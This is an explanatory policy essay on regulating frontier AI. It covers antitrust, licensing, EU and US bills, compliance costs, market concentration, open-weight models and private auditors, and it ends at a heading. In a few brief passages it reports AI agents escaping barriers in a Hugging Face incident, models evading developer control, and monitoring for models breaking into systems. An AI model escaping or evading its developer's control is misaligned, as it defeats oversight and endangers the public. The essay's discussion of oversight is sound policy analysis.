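European law also makes an agreed slowdown difficult. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including those that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". A slowdown fits that description almost exactly. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel. The treaty allows an agreement if it improves production or promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place. A joint programme of safety tests could meet those conditions. A slowdown by all the leading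 developers would have difficulty meeting the last one, and they would also have to show that a less restrictive measure would not work.

### From agreement to legislation

By the end of November Amodei was putting more weight on steps that avoid the antitrust problem. Anthropic moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, and will delay it further if its safeguards are not ready, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). It is also testing a 14-day wait before using a newly trained frontier model for research on making the next one more capable. Anthropic needs no waiver for these steps because it can take them without consulting competitors, but they do not bind those competitors. The 14-day wait is also far shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require.

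A law would deal with both problems. Felstead considers legislation the cleanest solution, because a company that obeys a legal duty to stop at a danger threshold has not conspired with anyone. But the developers would give up control of the terms, and a public authority would have to decide what counts as dangerous and how long everyone must wait.

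## One regulator's rules for every developer

Aircraft makers already compete under rules that governments apply to all of them. Boeing and Airbus are fierce rivals, but neither can sell an airliner in the United States until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has approved its design.

In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed regulating frontier AI the way the FAA regulates aviation. Powerful models would have to pass safety tests, and the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* said his ideas went far beyond anything Washington was then seriously considering.

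Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, may release a model without the European Commission's approval. They must assess and reduce the risks, and the Commission can intervene later. The Act's duties for these developers have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026.

In June, two members of the House of Representatives, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, published a 269-page draft that the main American proposal grew out of. They later split the draft up, and its safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The House column below combines the June draft with the emergency power in the FRONTIER Act.

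| | Amodei's proposal | EU AI Act | House proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Models above a threshold of computing power | All general-purpose models, with extra duties above a threshold | Developers of the most powerful models with revenue above $500 million |
| What needs testing | Four named dangers | Risks large enough to affect the whole EU market | Risks of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage |
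| Who judges | A government agency, or private testers it authorises | The developer, then the Commission | Licensed auditors, and the commerce secretary in an emergency |
| What the authority can stop | Release | Sale in the EU | Development, release and internal use |
| Largest fine | Not specified | 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is higher | $1 million per violation per day |

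### Who is covered and what they must test

A developer would like a rule that restricts its rivals but not its own models. The EU presumes that a model needs the strictest treatment if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A developer could stay below such a threshold by training a smaller model on a larger model's answers, or by using less computing power in training and more when the model answers questions. The European Commission can also apply the strictest treatment to models below the threshold, which makes these methods less reliable.

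The June draft also used revenue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). That would exclude a start-up that has raised billions of dollars from investors but has nothing to sell yet, however dangerous its model.

Amodei wants outside testers to examine four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The June draft covers foreseeable risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage, when a model helps make a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or acts harmfully without meaningful human oversight. Developers can learn from any published list what the examiners will look for, so a hurried developer can prepare its model for those tests and neglect everything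 else.

A more serious weakness in the draft is that each developer writes its own safety plan, and auditors check whether it has followed that plan. A developer with a vague plan can pass every audit while spending less than a rival with a demanding one. In the example of A and B, such a law would punish either company for breaking a promise but let both promise very little. The common rule has its full effect only if the authority also sets a minimum standard for the plans. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition of other groups asked the Senate for this in September, writing that the government, not the companies, should set binding standards.

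Senators were then discussing a broader duty of care, under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Such a duty can cover dangers that nobody thought to list. But a developer could argue that its precautions are reasonable because no rival does more, and if regulators accepted that, the standard would be whatever competing developers already did. American courts have sometimes rejected this kind of argument. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs lacked working radios, although few owners supplied them at the time.

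### Who judges and what they can stop

Independent testers solve part of the problem of companies evaluating their own models. In October, Anthropic was privately showing members of Congress its own draft bill, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The bill would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator that hoped for more work would still have a reason to be lenient, and a developer would have a reason to pick one known for leniency. The European Commission is in a stronger position because it can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, with access to the source code if necessary, but it relies on the developer's own assessment until it decides to use those powers.

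Who has the burden of proof probably matters more than who does the testing. A developer that needs a licence has to show that its model is safe enough, so unresolved doubts keep the model off the market. With an emergency power, the model stays in use until the government shows that it is dangerous, so the developer benefits from not looking too hard for problems.

Both American texts put that burden on the government. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) explains that the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Under Anthropic's narrower draft, the danger would have to be foreseeable and imminent, exceed the same limits of 50 people or $1 billion, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The Commerce Department would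 also have to persuade a federal judge. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called this draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion in damage. The expected loss is $5 billion, five times the limit in Anthropic's draft, but a judge might well decide that a 1% chance is not an imminent risk. A licensing authority could refuse the same model simply because its developer had not ruled out the danger.

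Amodei wants the power to block confined to his four dangers, with protections against favouritism. An official could use that power against a company for political reasons, which is a good reason to restrict it. Amodei's company, Anthropic, has some experience of this. CNA reports that the Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Congress had passed no federal AI law, so legislation might limit the government's power over developers as well as extend it.

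A block on release also leaves a developer free to use the model internally, including to build the next one. The EU's AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and a developer can keep a model out of Europe and sell it elsewhere. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power closes much of this gap because it covers development and internal use. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face incident ran on an unreleased model, so a regulator that looked only at releases would have missed it. But an official can suspend internal use only after finding out about it, which again requires inspectors inside the company.

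### What a breach would cost

Evading a rule is profitable if the gain exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. Under the June draft, the maximum penalty for one violation lasting a year would be $365 million. That is 73% of annual revenue for a developer just above the $500 million threshold, but only 0.7% for one with revenue of $50 billion. The EU's maximum fine for the larger developer would be $1.5 billion. If the Commission caught one violation in three, the expected fine would be $500 million, or 1% of a year's revenue, and a lead of several months over a rival could easily be worth more.

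Losing the right to sell a model would hurt a large developer far more than either fine. But once hospitals and banks depend on the model, withdrawing it harms them too, so a developer may reasonably expect the authority to hesitate. Refusing approval before release harms fewer people and is therefore a more believable threat, which is a strong practical argument for requiring approval in advance.

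### The American bills after the election

Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote on a combined package in December. The November elections gave the Democrats control of both chambers from January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that Trahan is rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to her changes. Her version would add audits of AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement, which would bring the bill closer to covering the activity that Amodei and others most want to slow.

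The Senate has made less progress. Its negotiators wanted a duty of care, a power to block unsafe models and a federal override of state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that talks between Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar had stalled by the end of September. Cruz still hopes for agreement on catastrophic risk in the new Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. Maria Cantwell, who may succeed him as chair of the Commerce Committee, has proposed federal safety standards and independent audits before release, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*.

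The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that lawmakers had no clear consensus on the core of a law or on whether it should override state rules. President Trump has resisted anything that might hold the industry back. Democrats will have 56 of 100 senators and about 60% of the House, short of the two-thirds in each chamber needed to override his veto. A strict federal rule therefore needs either his support or many Republican votes.

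### The White House accord

For now, the nearest thing to a national rule in the United States is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Musk's AI company and the chipmaker Nvidia signed on 29 September. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists its four layers of control:

- Controls during training and use monitor whether a model behaves as intended, including whether it breaks into other systems.
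- An internal team checks that these controls work and fixes problems.
- An outside auditor checks them independently.
- An independent committee of the company's board reviews the audits and makes sure that the company acts on them.

A company that did all this conscientiously would probably be safer. But the companies joined voluntarily, the accord contains no penalties, and Trump described it as only "morally binding". The accord does not require them to publish the audit results, as Gan notes, so a developer could ignore an unwelcome finding without its rivals or customers knowing. The FTC is investigating several AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices and might act against one that publicly claimed to follow the accord but did not. But that would punish only the false claim, so a company could avoid the risk by promising less.

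The accord also leaves each lab with as much to gain from finishing early as before, so Gan expects it not to slow the race. In his model, the labs speed up, because another month of delay removes less danger when development is safer. The compulsory safety share of 25% still lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 53.6%. His formulas give about 46% if the labs also kept their research at its old level, so the faster race cancels roughly a quarter of the benefit.

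The same thing happens if audits make safety research more productive. A 25% improvement would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if the labs didn't change speed, but they respond by raising their research share from 50% to 61%, so the probability falls only to 66%. These figures depend on the invented inputs of Gan's model, which does not measure how well audits work. An auditor who spotted a faulty barrier before an agent escaped through it could prevent harm however fast the labs were moving.

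Gan adds that putting the four layers into law would make them binding but still let each lab choose its own pace. That criticism also applies to much of the proposed legislation. Even the licence Amodei proposed in June would slow a developer's releases without necessarily slowing its internal research. But the 60-to-90-day waiting period he proposed in November would delay the use of each new model to build the next.

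### What a regulator doesn't know

A regulator has to judge AI systems that their own makers understand poorly, using information that comes mostly from those makers. Regulation has failed even in aviation, where the task is easier. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX without fully understanding it, and Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its technical pilots had deceived the agency about a flight-control system. Two of the airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after that system repeatedly pushed their noses down.

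Amodei argues that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew enough about the risks to write good binding rules, so Anthropic supported laws that required only disclosure. He also draws on the company's voluntary safety policy to argue that, with a fixed list of requirements, the ones that matter very little can end up taking 95% of the effort, while some of the largest risks are missing from the list. A company can rewrite its own policy in a few weeks, but Congress may need years to amend a law.

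Congress could reduce this problem by putting only the duty and the powers into law and letting an agency set and update the tests. Cantwell's framework gives that task to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal body that already writes technical standards. This makes the rules quicker to change but gives officials more discretion.

Review also takes time. Amodei writes that a new drug typically spends seven or eight years in the approval process. By contrast, an order that Trump signed in June asks developers to submit their models voluntarily and gives agencies up to 30 days to test them for cyber risks, according to CNA's *US House lawmakers release draft bill to prohibit state AI rules*. The House's June draft bill would require an audit every six months. In Gan's baseline, the second half of the capability gain takes about three months and accounts for three quarters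 of the danger, so all of it could happen between two audits. An authority would need continuous access, or a rule that development stops at certain points until the tests are finished.

### When everyone shares the same mistake

Critics of a single rule also point out that it spreads one authority's errors to the whole industry. If every developer uses the same test, and it has a 30% chance of missing a certain danger, there is a 30% chance that they all miss it. If five developers each use their own test of the same quality, and the tests fail independently, the chance that all five miss the danger is only 0.2%, but the chance that at least one does is 83%. The shared test is therefore safer if one careless release is enough for a catastrophe.

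So variety gives less protection against catastrophe than the objection implies, unless the developer that finds the danger warns the others in time. The calculation also depends on the authority's test being as good as the developers' own, which is doubtful if the authority knows less than they do. A sensible rule would therefore let developers add their own tests and require them to report what they find.

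The objection is stronger when the rule is too strict. If one of five developers wrongly decides that a useful medical model is dangerous, patients can get a similar model from the other four, but a regulator that makes the same mistake stops all five from supplying one.

Whether states may go further than the federal government matters for the same reason. The June draft would have stopped states for three years from regulating how companies develop models. If Congress sets a weak standard and forbids anything stronger, its mistake applies everywhere. Trahan's revision would override only weaker state laws, so a state could correct a federal rule that was too lax, although not one that was too strict. But developers would then have to follow several sets of rules.

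### Whether mistakes can be undone

One reply to all these worries is that legislators can correct a bad rule, but the harm from an unrestrained race may be irreversible. The FAA mistakenly certified the 737 MAX, grounded it for 20 months after two crashes, and let it fly again once Boeing had changed the software. The harm from those crashes was terrible but limited, whereas the first large AI failure might leave no opportunity to improve the rules.

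But some harms from a mistaken rule are irreversible. If a rule needlessly delays a medicine, repealing it later does nothing for the patients who died waiting. The decision therefore depends on the size and probability of the harms with and without the rule. If a catastrophe would be 100 times as bad as the losses from a delay, the delay is worth accepting when it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than one percentage point. Someone who believes that the danger is tiny, or that the regulator's tests would miss it, can consistently reject the rule.

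The reply also depends on legislators correcting their mistakes. The June draft's transparency and audit rules were meant to ensure this by expiring after three years unless Congress renewed them. An expiry date ends a bad rule without Congress having to repeal it, but it would also end a good one if Congress were deadlocked, possibly when models were far more dangerous. It also wouldn't guarantee a fair review, because companies that had learned to profit from the rule would lobby to keep it.

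## Whether safety regulation entrenches the largest developers

A safety rule that applies equally to every developer can still harm small ones most. Some compliance costs are the same whatever a company's size, so they take a larger share of a small company's revenue. Large developers may also shape the rules to their own advantage, which is known as regulatory capture. Companies that publish open-weight models may face duties they cannot carry out, because they cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it.

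A safety rule that drove small developers out of the market would centralise development as well as rule-making. That might slow the race between developers, but customers would have fewer suppliers, and the remaining companies would have more power over everyone who depends on them.

### A fixed cost and an exemption

Suppose a law requires safety plans, tests and audits that cost every developer $10 million a year.

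| | Small developer | Developer just over the threshold | Large developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $40 million | $510 million | $20 billion |
| Cost with no exemption | 25% of revenue | 2% | 0.05% |
| Cost if revenue below $500 million is exempt | Nothing | 2% | 0.05% |

Without an exemption, the small developer would have to raise its prices by a quarter to recover the cost, even if it lost no customers. The cost would barely affect the large developer. The exemption solves the small developer's problem but creates a milder one for a company that outgrows it. If that company has a 10% profit margin, the new cost takes about a fifth of its profit. Legislators could make the increase gradual by phasing in the duties.

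California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, has a threshold of this kind. According to McGuireWoods' *California’s First-in-the-Nation Frontier AI Law Sets Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025), it covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and defines a large developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million. Affiliates' revenue counts towards this figure, so a technology giant can't avoid the definition by putting its AI laboratory in a small subsidiary.

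Revenue is a poor measure of what a start-up can afford if investors pay most of its bills. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) therefore compares compliance costs with the total investment needed to build a model. By that measure, $10 million in compliance costs adds 10% to the cost of a $100 million model and 1% to the cost of a $1 billion model. The small developer is still at a disadvantage, but a much smaller one than a comparison with revenue suggests.

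Many precautions also cost more as a company grows. At the 20% computing overhead of OpenAI's monitoring, a developer that spends $10 million on computing would pay $2 million for monitoring, and one that spends $10 billion would pay $2 billion. A rule requiring it would raise both companies' costs in proportion. Rules favour larger developers when compliance costs about the same for any model, as with testing whether a model can help design a biological weapon.

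### What officials expect compliance to cost

Official estimates are much lower than $10 million, but most of them cover only paperwork. In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that developers of the most advanced models report to it every quarter. It expected this to take a total of 5,000 hours a year for at most 15 companies, according to *How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S.?*, a post on the forum LessWrong. For 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or $33,500 at the hourly rate for lawyers that California's economists used for a different rule. Three trade associations told the department that its estimate was much too low, and the head of a payments company put the cost at between $570,000 and $815,500 a year. Even $815,500 is less than 0.2% of revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue.

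The burden can be much heavier on companies that build products with AI. According to *How to Comply With the EU’s AI Act*, Germany's Federal Statistical Office estimated that complying with the EU's AI Act would cost about $600,000 at the start and $100,000 a year for each high-risk system. These systems include software that screens job applicants. A start-up with revenue of $2 million would have to spend 30% of it on the initial cost of one such system, while a frontier developer could afford that cost many times over.

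Funding a new regulator could cost developers more than the paperwork. The California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) estimated that a proposed state commission for frontier AI companies would cost tens of millions of dollars a year, mostly paid from fees, assessments and penalties. If the commission cost $50 million and five companies split the bill equally, each would pay the $10 million in the example. Setting fees in proportion to revenue would remove the advantage that equal fees give larger companies.

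None of these estimates includes the cost of withholding a model while its developer fixes a danger. That could easily be the largest cost, and it depends on how much money the developer has to keep operating during the delay.

### What happened after Europe's privacy law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) provides better evidence than cost estimates do, because researchers could observe what companies did under it. Regulators began enforcing it on 25 May 2018. It restricts how companies of any size, anywhere in the world, use the personal data of people in the EU.

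Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied the outside suppliers that websites use for advertising, hosting and audience measurement. They repeatedly visited more than 27,000 websites during 2018, simulating a user in France, and recorded which suppliers each site contacted. One week after enforcement began, the sites were using 15% fewer suppliers.

They measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all the firms' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and five equal firms score 5 × 20² = 2,000. The index for website suppliers rose 17%, from 146 to 171. Websites mostly kept the biggest suppliers. When a site that had used both Google's advertising platform and another advertising supplier dropped one of them, it kept Google's 98.9% of the time.

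By the end of 2018 both measures had returned to their starting levels, except in advertising, where concentration was still 6.3% higher. The later figures are harder to interpret, because websites had already been adding suppliers for years and Johnson and colleagues had no unaffected group to compare them with. Regulators also issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, so some websites may have gone back to their earlier practices. The initial effect is more convincing, since about three quarters of the drop came within days of the deadline.

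Phone apps suffered more lasting damage. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the rate of new releases fell by 47.2%. The apps that disappeared had few users, so losing them probably did little harm. But the number of new apps that became successful also fell by more than 40%, according to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*. Developers cannot predict which apps will succeed, so a cost that deters half of new apps also prevents many of the successes. Janßen and colleagues use an economic model to estimate that the benefit consumers get from apps would eventually fall by about a third, not counting the value of better privacy.

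The researchers had trouble finding apps that the law did not affect, so other changes in the market could explain part of the decline. The number of new apps was already falling before May 2018, which they attribute to developers preparing for the law. Apple's store had a similar decline, so a change in Google's policies is unlikely to be the cause. In their survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had removed an app because of new requirements and costs.

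The app study is weak evidence about frontier developers. About 200,000 new apps appeared every quarter before the law, many with so little revenue that a few thousand dollars in legal fees could determine whether they survived. A company about to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model won't abandon it over that amount. The study is better evidence of what would happen if AI rules applied to every small company that builds on someone else's model.

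The supplier study is more relevant, because the websites could choose their suppliers and favoured the largest. A hospital that is legally responsible for its AI system may likewise prefer a famous developer with a large legal department. Exempting small developers would not prevent this and could make it worse, because an exempt developer would have no official audit to show its customers. Small developers should at least be able to volunteer for the audit at an affordable price.

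### How concentrated the industry already is

Frontier AI was concentrated before any safety law applied to it. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, count roughly four developers at the frontier, and Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026) quotes a White House official who counted at least five. Four equal firms would score 2,500 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman concentration index. If their shares were 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, they would score 3,000. The 2010 American merger guidelines called a market highly concentrated above 2,500, and the 2023 version lowered that threshold to 1,800. Even five equal developers would exceed the new threshold, with a score of 2,000.

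Some of these companies also own stakes in others. Google has invested in Anthropic, a direct competitor. Amazon, another investor in Anthropic, joined a funding round for OpenAI in February 2026. An investor with stakes in two rivals gains less when one takes customers from the other. Goldstein and Salib reply that start-ups have always raised money from successful companies, and that none of these investors owns or controls outright the developer it invested in.

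The index does not measure how hard the companies compete. Within a few years, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Musk's xAI have each had a plausible claim to the world's best model. Prices have also fallen fast. OpenAI charged $10 for a million tokens (word fragments) of input to its o3 model, and $1.25 for the more capable GPT-5 in August 2025. Technical progress would probably have lowered prices under a monopoly too, so the fact that the lead has changed hands is better evidence of competition.

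Developers just behind the frontier add to the pressure. OpenAI spent over $100 million training GPT-4, the best model of 2023. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending just over $5 million to train V3, which was better than GPT-4 and only slightly behind OpenAI's best model at the time. The $5 million excludes the research that made such cheap training possible. DeepSeek published V3's weights, so other companies could use the model without paying for its training or the research behind it. Goldstein and Salib estimate that freely available models lag about six months behind the best models.

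### Whether AI is a natural monopoly

If the AI industry would end up with one or two companies even without safety regulation, regulation can hardly be the main cause of its concentration. Economists call a market a natural monopoly when one firm can supply it more cheaply than two. AI may be one, because training a model is expensive and answering each additional question is cheap. When two companies each train a model, they pay the large training cost twice between them.

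Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra's *Concentrating Intelligence* (2025) describes fierce competition today but strong forces toward concentration. The cost of training keeps rising, and larger developers can spread it over more customers and uses. Companies that also own chips, data centres or popular software have further advantages. A developer that is ahead could extend its lead by using its own AI to improve its next model.

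Goldstein and Salib think the market is more open than it looks. They estimate that training a model like GPT-5 costs perhaps $1 billion, while OpenAI expected revenue of more than $13 billion in 2025. A market that large can support several such models. They also argue that developers now improve models mainly by training them on problems with checkable answers, so a company with more users doesn't automatically build a better model. And some customers prefer one company's product even if another's is cheaper.

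Their most important argument is that being slightly behind is a small disadvantage, because performance improves very slowly with extra computing power. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020), which they cite, found that a model's prediction error falls roughly in proportion to *C*^(−0.05), where *C* is the computing power used in training. A developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power would therefore have an error only about 12% higher, since 10^0.05 ≈ 1.12. Researchers also keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power. A leader can charge high prices only until the followers catch up.

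This argument is convincing for ordinary uses, where a six-month-old model is often good enough. It is weaker if a small difference in error rate determines whether a model can do a job. It could fail if the leader's AI speeds up the leader's own research, because a six-month lead would then grow instead of shrinking. Goldstein and Salib point out that most of the warnings about concentration predate DeepSeek's success, but they don't examine this possibility in detail. They also leave out the markets for chips and cloud computing, which they agree are more concentrated.

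Their argument implies that competition depends on the followers. A law that added 0.05% to a leader's costs would barely affect the market, but one that stopped DeepSeek's successors from publishing their models could affect it a great deal.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, thinks the leading developers are using the fear of AI to protect themselves. In a blog post quoted by The Indian Express, he called Amodei's September proposal the latest of several efforts by "Silicon Valley incumbents" to shape regulation. If AI is as important as the companies claim, he wrote, its rules "cannot be written by a small group of commercially aligned companies". Ferguson of the FTC has a similar suspicion.

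The charge can be true even if nobody is lying. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle observed that Baptists, who thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, both supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales. A single AI company can be in both positions, sincerely afraid of the technology and likely to profit from rules that hold back its rivals. When a developer explains the dangers to officials, it can also steer them, even unintentionally, toward the tests it already runs and away from the dangers it handles badly.

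Gomez has a commercial interest too. In *Cohere CEO on G7 leaders’ choice* (Gomez, 2026), he warned that countries were dangerously dependent on a handful of big technology companies, and reducing that dependence is also a reason for them to buy from Cohere.

One reply to the claim that large developers want expensive rules to keep smaller rivals out is that most of them opposed such rules in California. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta criticised SB 1047, an earlier and tougher bill than SB 53, and the governor vetoed it. Anthropic eventually judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that SB 1047 would have required annual outside audits and allowed penalties of up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation, or $100 million for a model that took $1 billion of computing to train. SB 53 requires no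 such audits and limits the penalty to $1 million.

But companies can also capture regulation by weakening it. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts worried mainly that the industry's influence would lead to weak rules, no rules, or rules that stressed some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials discuss. These are the opinions of a small group and don't measure how often capture occurs. Still, they fit what happened to SB 1047 better than the theory that incumbents want the strictest possible law does.

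The two kinds of capture need different remedies. An exemption for small companies protects them from an expensive law, but doesn't strengthen a law too weak to restrain the large ones. To prevent a weak law, officials need their own experts and tests, so they can set a standard without relying on the companies that must meet it.

### When capability gets cheaper

Exemptions work only while the dangerous models come from large developers. The computing power needed to reach a given capability halves about every eight months, according to an estimate by the research group Epoch AI cited by Goldstein and Salib. A model that takes 4 × 10^26 operations today is well above California's threshold of 10^26. At that rate, a developer could match it with 10^26 operations after 16 months and 5 × 10^25 after two years. Epoch's uncertainty range for the halving time is about 5 to 14 months, so the computing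 power needed could fall to the threshold in as little as 10 months or as much as 28.

The threshold still has some value during that time. The first developers to reach a new capability have to examine it, and everyone else can use their findings to prepare. But a small developer that later builds an equally dangerous model has no duty to check whether the preparations worked.

Developers can also stay below a threshold through distillation, which means training a model on a larger one's answers. An early version of New York's RAISE Act covered distilled models, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025), but applied only to developers that spent more than $100 million on computing. A start-up that cheaply distilled a dangerous model would therefore have been exempt.

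A fixed threshold can also catch harmless models. As chips become cheaper, more companies will be able to afford 10^26 operations, including some whose models are years behind the frontier. Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California's AI Safety Law* reports that the Chamber of Progress, an industry group, has warned of both errors. According to the law firm ZwillGen, SB 53 recommends that future laws not rely on computing power alone.

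Lowering the threshold as training improves would keep the dangerous models covered, but it would gradually bring in the small companies the exemption was meant to protect. A test of what a model can do would separate dangerous models from harmless ones, but someone has to run it before anyone knows which models need further attention. The best compromise is probably a cheap first test for many developers, with expensive duties only for those whose models fail it. A public body could pay for the first test so small developers don't have to.

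### Duties that open-weight publishers cannot meet

A company that runs its model on its own computers can watch for misuse, block a customer, repair a safeguard or withdraw the model, but it can do none of this for copies that other people run from published weights. Users can also retrain those copies to remove the safeguards. If a law required developers to be able to stop misuse of every powerful model, nobody could legally publish the weights of one, however much they spent on compliance.

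The issue became urgent in the summer of 2026, when Chinese developers released several strong open-weight models. The Internet Governance Project (2026) reports that executives at Anthropic and OpenAI privately warned Washington that Chinese firms were catching up by distilling American models. Amid talk of a ban on open models, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter on 24 July asking the government not to restrict them. More than 100 companies signed it. Nvidia has a commercial interest in defending open models because it sells chips to people who run them.

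BetaKit's *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI* reports that OpenAI and Google signed too, which makes it harder to claim that all the leading developers want open models banned. Cohere's co-founder Nick Frosst defended publishing weights as an alternative to "tech oligarchy control". Anthropic did not sign. Willison quotes its response that it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". Amodei did, however, call for a crackdown on large-scale distillation, which would protect Anthropic's investment and might also slow the trailing competitors that keep its prices down.

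The EU's AI Act exempts publishers of open models from some paperwork, unless their models pose the most serious risks. Mondaq's *New era of compliance in the EU* predicts that the Act's requirements will make AI development less open, because developers will delay public access to their most advanced systems until they have tested them.

Safety and competition conflict directly over open models. A published model cannot be recalled, which is dangerous if it can help someone build a biological weapon, whether or not large companies profit from restricting it. But most open models are not that dangerous, and a rule that restricted them all alike would remove much of the competition that Goldstein and Salib rely on.

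Publishers can meet some duties as well as anyone else. They can test a model before releasing it, including a copy with its safeguards deliberately removed, and delay release while others prepare defences against any dangers the tests reveal. But if this delay lengthened the followers' lag from six months to a year, the leading developers could charge high prices for new capabilities for about twice as long.

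## Dividing oversight among auditors and private overseers

Governments employ few people who can run the tests that safety rules require, and developers have an interest in the results. Several proposals therefore assign the testing to private overseers, non-government bodies that audit or certify developers and are usually licensed or recognised by government. Under these proposals, the government sets the goals, several overseers check whether developers meet them, and developers continue to compete.

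### A market for oversight

Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, developed this idea in detail, building on their earlier *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). Gillian Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University. Jack Clark co-founded and works for Anthropic, a company that the overseers would examine. Hadfield and Clark argue that officials cannot turn a goal such as safety into technical tests quickly enough. Industry committees can, they say, but these committees are unelected, and many of the decisions are about values, such as how much risk to accept for a useful product.

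Their scheme has four steps, which they illustrate with the danger that a model could help terrorists make biological weapons.

1. The government sets an outcome. In this case, it might be high confidence that even skilled attackers cannot get a model to help them produce dangerous toxins.
2. It licenses overseers. A group of experts decides whether each applicant's methods can provide that confidence, and raises its demands as knowledge improves.
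3. Developers must hire a licensed overseer by a set date. They can choose which one and can switch later. The overseer can impose requirements on its clients and fine them.
4. The government audits the overseers, and suspends or revokes the licence of any that fail to achieve the outcome.

Every overseer has to achieve the same outcome, so in theory they compete only on cost and convenience. An overseer that finds a cheaper way to detect dangerous behaviour will win clients, which gives investors a reason to fund better tests. Overseers could also work in several countries, and each government would license those whose methods it trusts. The United States and China could then share some overseers without first agreeing on technical standards.

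Hadfield and Clark expect the scheme to make a government's job easier, because the government might have to watch only five or ten overseers instead of 1,000 companies. That advantage disappears at the frontier, where there are only four or five developers. They concede that a competitive market in oversight would be hard to sustain if only two or three companies needed it. Even with four developers and two overseers, an overseer could lose half its income if one client left.

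Rare disasters also make it hard to tell whether an overseer is effective. A government can judge the overseers of self-driving cars by counting accidents, but it cannot wait for several AI catastrophes to compare overseers' records. Suppose a lax overseer leaves a 1% chance of catastrophe each year and a careful one leaves 0.1%. After ten years, the lax overseer still has about a 90% chance of a clean record, compared with 99% for the careful one. Officials would have to test overseers directly, perhaps by giving each one a model with a hidden dangerous ability and seeing which of them find it. Hadfield and Clark suggest a similar test for drones, in which officials would try to break into systems that an overseer had approved.

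### What Illinois and California enacted

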